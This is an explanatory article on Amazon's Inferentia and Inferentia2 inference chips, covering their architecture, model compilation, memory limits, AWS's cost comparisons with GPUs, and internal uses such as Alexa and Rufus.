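# AWS Inferentia and Inferentia2: Amazon's chips for running trained AI models

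## What the chips were designed to do and how they work

AWS Inferentia and its successor, Inferentia2, are chips for running trained neural networks. Annapurna Labs, a chip-design company that Amazon owns, designed both for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Customers rent the chips by the hour as part of virtual servers, which AWS calls instances. Inf1 instances, available since December 2019, contain Inferentia chips, and Inf2 instances, available since April 2023, contain Inferentia2 chips. Amazon offered both as a cheaper alternative to graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose parallel chips, mostly from Nvidia, that many companies use for neural networks.

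A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in matrices. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network many examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the chip multiplies a new input through the matrices to produce an output, such as a translated sentence or a label for a photograph. A company may train a model once and then run inference on it millions of times, often with a user waiting. The important measures for inference are therefore latency (the time from a request to its answer), throughput (how many answers the hardware completes per second) and the cost of each answer.

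In a 2023 comparison of its two chips, AWS called it wasteful to run large models on training instances, because those instances cost more, use more energy and include faster networking and storage that inference does not use.

### Why Amazon built a chip for inference alone

Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, announced Inferentia on November 28, 2018, at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. He said that inference can drive up to 90 percent of a machine-learning application's computing costs (AIwire, *AWS Rolls 'Inferentia' Chip Amid Raft of New ML Services, Technologies*, 2018). In its press release, Amazon (2018) stated without qualification that nine dollars go to inference for every dollar that goes to training. Yet the makers of accelerators, Nvidia above all, had concentrated on training. Jassy gave this as the reason AWS set out to design a better chip for inference, according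 to Sverdlik (2018) in *Amazon Web Services Unveils Custom Machine Learning Inference Chip*.

The 90 percent figure is less certain than the press release suggests. A year later, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update* said the figure came from customers and again gave it as an upper limit. In December 2019, in ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 instance based on custom-built Inferentia chip*, Jassy applied it only to customers who do "a lot of machine learning at scale and in production". It is plausible for them, but a research group that trains constantly and serves few users would spend more on training than on inference.

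Jassy also complained that customers wasted GPU capacity when they ran inference on P3 instances, the most popular GPU servers on AWS for machine learning. They had to rent enough instances for their busiest hour, and Sverdlik reported Jassy's figure for average GPU utilization as 10 to 30 percent. On the same day as Inferentia, AWS announced Elastic Inference, a service that reduced this waste by renting out GPUs in smaller slices. Inferentia was for customers whom slices would not help, because their workloads filled whole GPUs or needed faster answers. It is unclear how much Inferentia would save them, because reports of the talk differ. AIwire quoted Jassy as promising "another 10 percent" on top of Elastic Inference, while Sverdlik reported a tenfold improvement.

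Designing a chip is expensive, but a cloud provider can earn the money back because it runs the same kind of work for thousands of customers on its own machines. AWS also had chip engineers from Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli company started in 2011 that Amazon bought in January 2015 and merged into AWS. The price was about $350 million, according to unnamed sources in Globes' *Amazon acquires Annapurna Labs for $350m*. Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, which Amazon published a decade later, describes the purchase as a bet that chips designed for cloud workloads would beat general-purpose hardware on performance and cost.

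### The first chip

The finished chip was slower than AWS had announced. AWS (2018) advertised "hundreds of TOPS" per chip (one TOPS is a trillion operations per second), and the press release promised hundreds of teraflops, the equivalent measure for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part and a wide range). Fortune (2019) reported that AWS released the chip to the public on December 3, 2019. According to AWS's *Inferentia Architecture*, it peaks at 128 TOPS on 8-bit integers and 64 teraflops on 16-bit floating-point numbers. Customers could reach thousands of TOPS only by renting the largest instance, which has 16 chips and a combined peak of 2,048 TOPS.

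Each chip has four NeuronCores, processing units that can run four separate models or share one. Each NeuronCore contains three engines, which AWS's *NeuronCore-v1 Architecture* distinguishes by how each output depends on the inputs. The scalar engine handles operations in which each output number depends on one input number, such as the simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers. The vector engine handles those in which each output depends on several inputs, such as averaging. The tensor engine handles matrix multiplication, which is by far the largest part of the work. Its peak is 16 teraflops, so the four tensor engines account for all of the chip's advertised 64.

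The tensor engine is a systolic array, a grid of small identical cells, each of which can multiply two numbers and add a third. The name comes from the pumping of the heart, since data moves through the grid in regular beats. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes the version in the second chip, where the grid has 128 rows and 128 columns. A multiplication goes like this:

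1. The engine loads a block of one matrix, typically the weights, into the grid. Every cell takes one number and holds it.
2. The other matrix, typically the inputs, streams in from the side. Each of its numbers travels along a row, from one cell to the next.
3. As a number passes, the cell multiplies it by the weight that it holds, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.
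4. At the bottom of each column a complete sum comes out, which is one entry of the result. If the matrices are larger than the grid, the engine works through them block by block and adds up the partial results in a small buffer.

For example, a column of two cells might hold the weights 2 and 5 and receive the inputs 3 and 4. The upper cell computes 3 × 2 and passes down 6. The lower cell computes 4 × 5, adds the 6 and puts out 26, the result the matrix product requires. The benefit is that no intermediate sum goes back to memory, and in the full grid the engine fetches each input once and uses it 128 times as the input moves across.

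The grid has 16,384 cells, each of which does two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per clock cycle, at 2.8 billion cycles per second. That makes 91.8 trillion operations per second, in line with the 92 teraflops that AWS gives for the engine. But the grid reaches this rate only with a long stream of inputs. A stream of 512 input columns takes about 512 cycles, but a single column takes about 64, because the engine can start such an instruction only about once every 64 cycles. An input that arrives alone therefore uses about one sixty-fourth of the engine's capacity, so operators of such chips like to collect several requests into a batch, although this increases latency.

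The chip also reduces computation by using less precise numbers. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, but a trained network can tolerate less precision. Inferentia's tensor engine accepts two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, and 8-bit integers (INT8). BF16 covers the same range as a 32-bit number but has fewer significant digits. This makes conversion easy, and Amazon's software does it automatically. INT8 doubles the peak speed, but the developer first has to map the model's weights onto 256 integer values and check that the answers are still good enough.

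Memory was the chip's weak point. Amazon used ordinary DRAM, which is cheap and made in huge volume. Each chip has 8 GB of it, with a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, so reading one gigabyte of weights takes 20 milliseconds. To compensate, Amazon put a large cache of fast memory on the chip itself. Software determines in advance what this cache holds, whereas most processors leave that to the hardware during operation. The software can also fetch data before an engine needs it. If a model is too large for one core's cache, a mode called NeuronCore Pipeline can spread the layers over several cores or chips, so that each core keeps its share of the weights in its cache and passes its results to the next.

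AWS sold the chip in four sizes of Inf1 instance, two with a single chip, one with 4 and one with 16. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf1 Architecture* lists the largest as having a total of 128 GB of chip memory and 800 GB per second of bandwidth, with direct links between the chips at 32 GB per second each.

### Compiling a model before it runs

A GPU can run a model written in PyTorch, a common programming framework for neural networks, one operation at a time as the program reaches each one. For Inferentia, the model must first be compiled with the Neuron SDK, Amazon's software kit for its AI chips. AWS demonstrates the procedure with ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. The developer loads the trained model and passes it, with one example input, to a function called *trace*, which runs the example through the model and records the operations. The compiler turns this record into a program for the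 chip, specifying which engine performs each operation and when each block of data moves into the cache. The developer saves the program as a file that servers can load repeatedly. The procedure adds only a few lines of code.

The compiler can plan all this only if it knows the size of every matrix in advance. On the first chip, it therefore fixes the input shape permanently, so a model compiled for pictures of 800 by 800 pixels accepts only that size. Real pictures and sentences vary in size, and AWS's *Running inference on variable input shapes with bucketing* describes two ways to handle this. Developers can compile for the largest input they expect and pad smaller ones with zeros. Or they can compile several copies of the model for different sizes, called buckets, and pad each input only up to the next bucket.

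Suppose pictures range from 400 by 400 to 800 by 800 pixels. If the only copy of the model is compiled for the largest size, the chip processes 56 percent more pixels than a 640 by 640 picture contains. With AWS's four example buckets (500, 600, 700 and 800 pixels square), that picture goes in the 700 bucket and the excess drops to 20 percent. The excess can be larger for pictures that aren't square. One of 440 by 540 has to go in the 600 bucket, which adds 52 percent. Text has the same problem. A sentence of 55 tokens (words or pieces of words) leaves more than half of the positions empty in a model compiled for 128, and a second copy compiled for 64 removes most of that waste.

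Every copy takes up memory, though, and each core's share of the 8 GB is only 2 GB. AWS gives a rule of thumb for how many copies fit:

$$\text{copies per core} \approx \frac{10^9}{\text{number of weights}}$$

This is 2 GB divided by two bytes per weight. A model with 100 million weights leaves room for ten copies, and one with 700 million for a single copy. For three billion weights the formula gives zero, so the developer has to split the model over several cores before considering buckets. The developer must also program the application to choose the right bucket, cap the size of inputs, and discard false results from the padding, such as an object detected in the blank margin of a picture. This matters little for a service with uniform inputs, but with text of unpredictable length it continually wastes arithmetic and engineers' time.

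### Inferentia2 and the growth of models

AWS (2022) announced a preview of the Inf2 instances on November 29, 2022, and included language models of more than 100 billion parameters among the intended uses. *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Instances for Low-Cost, High-Performance Generative AI Inference* announced general availability in April 2023. Models had grown from millions of parameters to billions, and the new chip's specifications show that memory bandwidth had become the old design's bottleneck. Bandwidth rose more than sixteenfold, while peak 16-bit speed roughly tripled.

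The extra bandwidth came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right next to the processor and connect to it over a very wide path. The figures below come from the two chips' architecture pages, AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture* being the newer, and from the matching pages on the instances, including AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Architecture*. (AWS uses gigabytes and the 7 percent larger gibibytes interchangeably for the same values, so small differences mean little.)

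| | Inferentia | Inferentia2 |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | November 2018 | November 2022 |
| General availability | December 2019 | April 2023 |
| NeuronCores per chip | 4 | 2 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 64 teraflops | 190 teraflops |
| Peak speed, 8-bit integers | 128 TOPS | 380 TOPS |
| Memory per chip | 8 GB DRAM | 32 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 50 GB/s | 820 GB/s |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 32 GB/s | 192 GB/s |
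| Largest instance | 16 chips, 128 GB, 0.8 TB/s, 1.0 petaflops | 12 chips, 384 GB, 9.8 TB/s, 2.3 petaflops |

The largest model that AWS said a single Inf2 instance could run has 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 350 GB. That is too much for the largest Inf1 instance, which could not hold the weights even at one byte each. The weights fit on the largest Inf2 instance with 34 GB to spare, but they must be spread across at least 11 of its 12 chips.

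Memory bandwidth then limits how fast the model can run. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read all the weights for each token. Reading 350 GB at 9.8 TB per second takes about 36 milliseconds, so a single user could get at most 28 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, would take 0.15 milliseconds at peak speed, so the engines would spend more than 99 percent of the time waiting for memory. Batching helps here as well, since one pass through the weights can serve many users. By the same figures, Inferentia2 needs about 230 simultaneous requests before arithmetic becomes the limit. The first chip would have needed nearly 1,300 whenever it had to read the weights from its DRAM. In practice, each open request also needs memory for its own intermediate results, and the remaining 34 GB limits how many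 can be open at once. Image models are much less sensitive to bandwidth because they apply the same weights repeatedly across a picture, so the first chip's slow memory was a more reasonable choice in 2018 than it looks now.

When the weights are spread over a dozen chips, the connections between them matter too. In tensor parallelism, the method AWS gives as an example, every chip holds a slice of each weight matrix and computes part of the result. The chips have to combine their parts many times for each token before the model can continue, so a slow link would delay all twelve. AWS's current documentation lists 192 GB per second per chip for NeuronLink-v2, the direct connection between Inferentia2 chips, which is six times the figure for the first generation. An older version of the same page listed 384 GB per second. Each chip has two such links, so the halving may only reflect a different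 way of counting.

Each chip has two cores of a new type, NeuronCore-v2, which Amazon's Trainium chips also use. According to AWS's *NeuronCore-v2 Architecture*, the new core's tensor engine is about six times as fast as the old one, and its vector engine is ten times as fast. AWS advertised "up to 10x lower latency" for Inf2 over Inf1. In a small benchmark AWS published, one of four cases came close to that. BERT-Large, a language model for analyzing text, took 3.1 milliseconds to process one sentence, compared with 28.2 on the first chip. The other three cases improved by factors of 4.3 to 5.1. Each result is an average of only ten calls, made one after another, so the test is a fair guide to latency but a poor guide to how much work either chip can do with all its cores busy.

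Inferentia2 also has a configurable 8-bit floating-point format, cFP8, that lets developers trade range against precision. It runs at the same 190 teraflops as the 16-bit formats, so it doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but it halves the memory the weights take up. The weights of the 175-billion-parameter model shrink to 175 GB, and the chips can read them in half the time. Whether the switch to 8 bits makes the answers worse depends on the model.

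NeuronCore-v2 also has a fourth engine, with eight small programmable processors, which makes the chip more flexible. Researchers keep inventing operations that fixed engines weren't designed for, and developers can write these as custom operators in C++ and run them on the chip itself.

The new processors also allow dynamic input shapes, meaning inputs whose size the compiler does not know in advance. AWS listed this among the chip's features at launch, but a comparison it published around the same time marked software support for dynamic shapes as "coming soon", along with control flow (loops and branches inside a model). As late as March 2026, AWS's *Autobucketing for Inference (torch-neuronx)* described a tool that packages several compiled copies of a model, each with a static input shape, into one. This saves developers from managing the copies by hand, but inputs must still be padded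 to fit one of the static shapes.

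## What the cost comparisons with GPUs show

AWS has marketed Inferentia mainly on cost, and since 2019 it has published figures comparing the chips with GPUs. The figures are hard to check because AWS seldom named the GPU and often left out the model or batch size.

### AWS's claims since 2019

When Inf1 instances went on sale in December 2019, Jassy said they would have three times the throughput of G4 instances and up to 40 percent lower cost per inference, as ZDNet reported. G4 instances contain Nvidia's T4, a small GPU intended for inference, so this was a reasonable comparison. ZDNet didn't give a model or batch size for these figures.

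AWS's notice *Amazon EC2 Inf1 instances* (June 2021) made a much larger claim, that Inf1 now had 12 times the throughput of "comparable GPU-based instances" on BERT base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. AWS credited a better compiler. This time it named the model but not the GPU or the batch size. AWS also cut Inf1's on-demand price (the hourly rate without a long-term commitment) by 38 percent.

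In October 2021, AWS (2021) told customers in China that Inf1 had up to 2.3 times the throughput of "comparable current generation GPU-based" instances, and up to 70 percent lower cost per inference. AWS repeated the twelvefold figure for BERT base in the same notice. Twelve is above the stated maximum of 2.3, so the two figures can't come from the same comparison. AWS must have changed the GPU, the software or the settings between them.

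AWS still claims up to 2.3 times higher throughput and up to 70 percent lower cost per inference for Inf1, but it has become vaguer about what it is comparing Inf1 with. In 2023 it cited "inference-optimized" instances, and on its current product page it mentions only "comparable Amazon EC2 instances". The figures probably still refer to GPUs from 2021 or earlier.

AWS claimed in November 2022 that Inf2 delivered up to 50 percent better performance per watt than GPU-based instances. Futurum Group's *AWS Launches Inf2 Instances for High-Performance Generative AI* repeated the other launch claims: up to three times the throughput of "other comparable" instances, up to eight times lower latency and up to 40 percent better price-performance. In its launch post, AWS named two Meta language models, OPT-30B and OPT-66B, with 30 and 66 billion parameters, but described the competing machines only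 as "comparable inference-optimized" instances.

AWS has been much more open about the speed of its own chips. Its documentation lists dozens of models with batch size, latency, software version and cost, but includes no GPU results for comparison.

### Checking the percentages

The cost of an inference follows from the rental price and the throughput:

$$\text{cost per inference} = \frac{\text{price per hour}}{\text{inferences per second} \times 3{,}600}$$

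AWS's *Inf2 Performance*, from April 2023, lists BERT base at 2,599 inferences per second on the smallest Inf2 instance, in batches of eight. At that speed and the on-demand price of $0.7582 an hour, a million inferences cost 8.1 cents.

Dividing the ratio of two machines' hourly prices by the ratio of their throughputs gives their relative cost per inference. The 2019 claims look odd because three times the throughput at 40 percent lower cost per inference would mean that the Inf1 instance rented for 1.8 times the price of the G4 instance. More likely, the two figures came from different models or instance sizes. The later claim of 2.3 times the throughput and 70 percent lower cost is easier to believe, since it would put Inf1's hourly price at 69 percent of the GPU instance's.

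Much of the improvement in savings from 40 to 70 percent could have come from the price cut. If an inference on Inf1 originally cost 60 percent as much as on a GPU, and GPU prices and speeds stayed fixed, a 38 percent price cut would bring that down to 37 percent (0.60 × 0.62), a saving of about 63 percent. Only 24 percent more throughput on Inf1 would then have been enough to reach the advertised 70 percent saving. AWS sets the rental prices of both its own chips and its GPU instances, so the savings reflect its pricing as well as the hardware.

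AWS has also described the Inf2 saving inconsistently. *Amazon EC2 Inf2 instances, optimized for generative AI, now available globally* (2023) advertises "40% better price performance", which means 1.4 times the work per dollar. Each inference then costs 1/1.4, or 71 percent, as much, a saving of 29 percent. *Amazon EC2 Inf2 instances now available in Korea* (2025) advertises "up to 40% lower inference costs", which would take 67 percent more work per dollar. The Korean notice is probably a mistake, because the current product page, *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Instances*, uses the older wording.

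A 29 percent saving is also much smaller than the 70 percent AWS advertises for the first chip, presumably because Inf2 was compared with newer and better GPUs. If both figures referred to the same GPU, an inference would cost 2.4 times as much on Inf2 as on Inf1, but in a small benchmark of the two chips that AWS published in 2023, Inf2 was cheaper in all four cases, by 23 to 63 percent. The benchmark also shows that a chip's gain in speed can be much larger than the saving in cost. The smallest Inf2 instance rented for 3.3 times the price of the smallest Inf1, so the "up to 4x higher throughput" that AWS advertised would save only 17 percent.

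The energy claim is the hardest to test. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (Sharma, 2025) lists Inferentia2's power consumption as not disclosed. A 50 percent improvement in performance per watt means a third less energy per inference, but AWS charges by the hour, so customers benefit financially only if AWS passes on the savings.

### Current prices

AWS's list prices per hour for Inf2 are as follows. A reservation commits the customer to one or three years.

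| Instance | Chips | On demand | One-year reservation | Three-year reservation | On demand, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inf2.xlarge | 1 | $0.76 | $0.45 | $0.30 | $0.76 |
| inf2.8xlarge | 1 | $1.97 | $1.81 | $0.79 | $1.97 |
| inf2.24xlarge | 6 | $6.49 | $3.89 | $2.60 | $1.08 |
| inf2.48xlarge | 12 | $12.98 | $7.79 | $5.19 | $1.08 |

The 8xlarge has the same single chip as the xlarge and costs more because it has eight times the processor cores and ordinary memory.

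The choice of pricing plan can affect the reported cost of inference more than years of software work. In AWS's *Inf2 Inference Performance*, from September 2025, BERT base runs at 2,646 inferences per second, only 2 percent faster than in 2023. The cost per million inferences still fell from 8.1 to 3.4 cents, because AWS had switched from the on-demand price to a reserved rate of about $0.33 an hour. Comparing the 3.4 cents with a GPU's on-demand cost therefore greatly overstates the saving. In February 2026 AWS added a warning that it keeps the benchmark scripts for historical reference and does not test them with recent versions of the Neuron SDK.

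### A worked example: tokens per dollar

The formula also gives a rough cost for running a language model on one Inferentia2 chip, calculated below from published specifications rather than measured.

The weights of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, take up 16 GB in 16-bit form, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Reading the weights once per token at about 820 GB per second limits a single user to 51 tokens per second. At $0.76 an hour, that comes to roughly $4.10 per million tokens.

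Batching spreads the cost of each pass over several users, but the chip must also read a key-value cache for each open request. This cache stores results from earlier tokens, which the model uses to produce the next one. According to Patel and Singh, the cache takes up 537 MB for a text of 4,096 tokens. The weights leave 16 GB of the chip's 32 GB free, enough for 29 such requests.

| Requests at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, per user | Cost per million tokens |
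|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 50 | 50 | $4.26 |
| 8 | 20.3 GB | 323 | 40 | $0.65 |
| 29 | 31.6 GB | 753 | 26 | $0.28 |

A full batch thus costs about a fifteenth as much per token as a single request, while each user's answer arrives at about half the speed. (The first row is slightly above $4.10 because it includes the cache.)

Real costs for one user at the on-demand price will be higher than $4.10, because the estimate leaves out the time needed to process the prompt and assumes that the chip always reads memory at full speed. AWS's results for the OPT models suggest that the memory assumption is optimistic. If the models' weights are in 16-bit form, the same reasoning limits OPT-66B to 74 tokens per second for one user on the 12-chip instance. AWS measured 14.9, about a fifth of that, and OPT-13B reached only a tenth of its limit. Those tests used early software and twelve chips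 that had to exchange results for every token, so a single chip should get closer to its limit.

Idle time raises the cost further. An instance that is busy a quarter of the day costs four times as much per token as one that is always busy. Jassy complained in 2018 that customers' GPUs were mostly idle.

Long texts can also force a customer onto a bigger instance. *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation*, from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, includes an example that sets up Llama 3.1 8B to serve eight requests of up to 16,512 tokens each. At the cache size above, the weights and caches would need about 33 GB, slightly more memory than one chip has. The example uses four chips for each copy of the model and runs three copies on the largest instance, at $12.98 an hour.

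Batch size affects the cost per token more than any advantage over GPUs that AWS has claimed. On the same 12-chip instance, OPT-66B cost $242 per million tokens when handling one request at a time and $4.92 in batches of 256, a factor of 49. GPU costs also depend on batch size. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) priced Nvidia's H100 at $5.50 an hour and found that the cost per million tokens varied greatly with the number of simultaneous requests. A cost comparison is therefore almost useless unless it gives the batch size for both chips.

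### Tests beside GPUs

The most detailed side-by-side test is by Biran and Kissos (2025), in *Adaptive Orchestration for Large-Scale Inference on Heterogeneous Accelerator Systems*. It isn't independent, since both authors work at Amazon. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text, on Inf2 and on instances with two Nvidia GPUs, the A10G and the L4. For each setup they increased the load until throughput levelled off and latency passed about 900 milliseconds, then divided the hourly price by the highest throughput. Here are their results, with throughput and cost recalculated relative to Inf2:

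| Setup | Price per hour | Latency | Throughput | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia2 | $0.758 | 0.67 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A10G, compiled model | $1.006 | 0.68 s | 0.86 | 1.55 |
| L4, compiled model | $0.805 | 0.96 s | 0.58 | 1.83 |
| A10G, uncompiled model | $1.006 | 0.92 s | 0.57 | 2.32 |

Inf2 was 35 percent cheaper per image than the A10G running a compiled model and 45 percent cheaper than the L4. Both savings are larger than the 29 percent that AWS's price-performance claim implies. The saving also depends on the GPU software. Compared with the same A10G running the uncompiled model, Inf2 was 57 percent cheaper.

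The absolute numbers are doubtful, though. Biran and Kissos give Inf2's throughput as 105 requests per second, whereas AWS lists 0.6 images per second for the same model and instance. The ratios hold only if the same error, perhaps a wrong unit, affects every row equally. Image generation suits the chip's fixed input shapes, so the result may not apply to language models.

Two sources give only weak evidence on cost. Cerebrium, a hosting company, wrote in *Getting better price performance latency and availability on AWS Trn1 Inf2 instances* that it had seen speeds similar to or better than those of the A10, L4 and A100 GPUs. It was announcing its own support for the instances, so it had a reason to praise them. The claim is also very broad, since the A100 is far faster than the L4. Hugging Face's *Llama-3.3-70b performance on AWS Inferentia2 (Latency & Throughput)* tests a 70-billion-parameter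 model on all 12 chips of the largest instance, at batch sizes of 1, 4 and 8. It covers only Inferentia2, so it doesn't show which hardware is cheaper.

Neither of the two academic surveys independently confirms AWS's claims. Sharma rates Inferentia2 "good" for fast answers to a single user and "excellent" for serving several models at once, but the survey's tables of measured speeds don't include the chip. The cost and energy figures in Patel and Singh come from AWS.

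### MLPerf

A shared benchmark would avoid most of these problems. The best known is MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. Companies test the same models under the same rules and publish the results. Inferentia results appeared in the April 2022 round, but Nvidia submitted them, and only for some of the benchmarks, as ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference V2.0 Results Discussion* noted.

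Nvidia wanted to show that Triton, its software for serving models, also worked on other companies' chips. Its *Getting the Best Performance on MLPerf Inference 2.0* reports that Inferentia with Triton reached 85 to 100 percent of the speed the chip reached with Amazon's software alone. This compares software on the same chip, so it doesn't show whether Inferentia beats a GPU.

AWS was not among the 19 organizations that took part in that round, though its competitor Microsoft Azure was. It was also missing in April 2025, when the participants included Oracle and Lambda, two other companies that rent out computing power (AIwire, 2025). Its absence is only weak evidence that the chips are slow. The analyst Karl Freund told Russell (2022), in *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where’s Everybody Else?*, that most companies don't think the benchmarks are worth the enormous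 effort. Still, AWS chose not to use them to answer doubts about its own comparisons.

### Inf2 beside the GPUs of 2026

Inf2's on-demand price has barely changed since 2023, but customers can now rent better GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances are now generally available* (2026) introduced instances with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as an Inferentia2 chip. AWS advertised them as having up to 2.3 times the inference performance of the older G6e instances, which use Nvidia's L40S.

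*Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) tested both GPUs with one language model, at 16 combinations of input and output length and five levels of simultaneous requests. As of September 2026, the G7e instance cost $3.363 an hour and the G6e $1.861. Despite the higher price, the G7e was typically 1 to 15 percent cheaper per request because it was about twice as fast. The test did not include Inf2, but at $0.76 an hour, one Inferentia2 chip would need 41 percent of the L40S's throughput to match it on cost, and 23 percent of the RTX PRO 6000's. Inf2 could well still be cheaper for a model that fits on one chip.

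It is harder to save money with Inferentia2 on larger models. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB for its weights, which fit on a single RTX PRO 6000 with 36 GB to spare. The weights would nearly fill two Inferentia2 chips, but AWS sells no instance size between one chip and six, so the customer would have to rent the six-chip instance at $6.49 an hour. That instance would need 1.9 times the throughput of the G7e instance to break even. Its six chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 4.9 TB per second, so they might reach that throughput, but only if the customer has enough requests to keep all six busy.

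## What users reported, from Alexa to outside companies

### How Alexa's voice moved to Inferentia

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is the best-documented early use of Inferentia. In November 2020, AWS, in *Majority of Alexa Now Running on Faster, More Cost-Effective Amazon EC2 Inf1*, announced that the Alexa team had moved the "vast majority" of its GPU-based inference to Inf1 instances. How much of Alexa that covered depends on which steps had been using GPUs. A request for the weather goes through five:

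1. A chip in the speaker detects the word "Alexa", and the device streams the recording to Amazon's cloud.
2. Automatic speech recognition converts the sound to text.
3. Natural language understanding turns the text into an intent, such as "GetWeatherForecast", with details such as the user's postcode.
4. Alexa sends the intent to a weather service, which returns the text of the answer.
5. Text-to-speech turns the answer into audio, which starts streaming back before the whole sentence is ready.

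Alexa's three main inference workloads are speech recognition, language understanding and text-to-speech. Only text-to-speech had started out on GPUs, so the migration probably mostly involved that workload, which produces Alexa's voice. AWS didn't say whether the other two also moved.

The reported gains, 25 percent lower end-to-end latency and 30 percent lower cost than on GPU instances, are also for text-to-speech alone. If the other steps took as long as before, a user's total wait fell by less than 25 percent. Other accounts soon described the gains more broadly. Amazon wrote in an article from the same autumn that the chip had cut the cost of running inference on Alexa by almost a third, and Hellard's *AWS ditches Nvidia for in-house 'Inferentia' silicon* applied both percentages to Alexa processing in general.

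Generating speech had come to require a lot of computation because Amazon wanted it to sound natural. Older systems strung together recorded pieces of speech. A neural network generates the sound itself, and listeners find the result much more natural, according to Amazon Science's *Varying speaking styles with neural text-to-speech*. Amazon said a three-second reply took 270 billion floating-point operations and contained about 72,000 "snippets of sound". These are probably individual audio samples, since three seconds of audio at 24,000 samples per second contain 72,000 samples. If so, each sample takes about 3.75 million operations.

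At Inferentia's peak speed, the whole reply would take about 4 milliseconds. No real system gets close to that, and a voice assistant can't keep users waiting while it collects a large batch of requests. AWS advertised the chip as optimized for throughput at small batch sizes, and cited voice generation as a use that benefits. The large on-chip cache probably helped too, if the speech model was small enough to stay in it.

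Amazon said it would use the savings to run more sophisticated models and improve Alexa's intonation. With latency cut by 25 percent, it could run a model that takes a third longer without making users wait longer than before. Amazon didn't say which models it added.

### The hardware behind Alexa+

Which chips run Alexa+, the newer version built on large language models, is less clear. At AWS's re:Invent conference in 2025, its engineers said the system chooses among many smaller models built for single tasks and several language models it gets through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from various developers. In Kazuya's transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the engineers mention GPU costs but never Inferentia or Trainium.

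Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, according to Schultz, so some Alexa+ requests probably run on it too. Amazon also expects to need many GPUs for Alexa. In July 2026, Business Insider reported on leaked plans for Moonraker, an unreleased project to let Alexa carry out multi-step tasks. The plans projected more than $100 million in GPU costs for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's secret 'Moonraker' project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*. Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026) reported that the projected cost had prompted an internal debate about delaying the project or scaling it back.

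AWS still lists Alexa among Inf1 adopters, and some of the older speech models may well still run on it. But there is no public evidence that Inferentia runs the language models in Alexa+. Amazon (2026) described the first chip as well suited to the AI workloads of 2018 to 2021, and said that large language models required something different.

### Other uses inside Amazon

Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, was still moving to Inferentia in November 2020. AWS reported one-eighth the latency and twice the throughput of GPU instances for models such as object classification. If both figures come from the same test, the GPU was working on four times as many images at once, because the average number of requests in progress equals throughput multiplied by latency. Part of the latency gain may therefore come from smaller batches.

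CodeWhisperer, a programming assistant that suggests code as the user types, ran a model with billions of parameters on Inf2. According to AWS, its general manager reported the same latency as on "training optimized GPU instances" for long inputs and outputs, with savings in cost and power, but gave no figure for the savings. The speed claim is modest, but equal latency is useful if Inf2 costs less to rent.

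Amazon Search was only "planning to power our new shopping experiences" with language models on Inf2 when it became generally available in 2023, according to a vice president there.

### Rufus

The largest reported use of Inferentia2 is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. *Scaling Rufus, the Amazon generative AI-powered conversational shopping assistant*, an AWS post copied by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, describes how Rufus ran during Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, in 2024. Amazon used over 80,000 Inferentia and Trainium chips in three regions. They produced an average of 3 million tokens a minute, and 99 percent of users began receiving an answer in under a second.

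The same model ran on both Inferentia2 and Trainium with only the number of cores sharing it changed. On Inf2, 24 cores shared the model, so each copy used all 12 chips of the largest instance. Trainium instances had about 20 percent better latency and throughput.

The number of chips is a poor guide to how efficiently they worked. Three million tokens a minute comes to only 0.6 tokens per second per chip, half the rate AWS measured when a single user ran OPT-66B on 12 chips. At Inf2's list price of $1.08 per chip-hour, a million tokens would have cost about $480. But Amazon doesn't pay itself list prices, and it presumably sized the fleet for the busiest moments. Some of the chips may also have run other models whose tokens aren't included in the average.

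The Rufus team reported costs 4.5 times lower than "other evaluated solutions", and 54 percent better performance per watt. *Amazon at MLSys* (Gopinath, 2026) described the alternatives as GPU-based. A 4.5-fold reduction is a saving of 78 percent, far more than the 29 percent that AWS's general claim for Inf2 implies. Software may explain part of the difference. The team worked with Annapurna Labs to store the weights as 8-bit integers and add continuous batching, and Amazon hasn't said whether the GPU systems had the same improvements.

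With ordinary (static) batching, the server waits for every answer in a batch to finish before it starts the next batch. Suppose seven answers have 50 tokens each and an eighth has 400. The batch runs for 400 steps and produces 750 tokens, though it has room for 3,200. With continuous batching, the server checks after every token whether an answer has finished and gives its place to a new request. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* explains that this matters because answer lengths are hard to predict.

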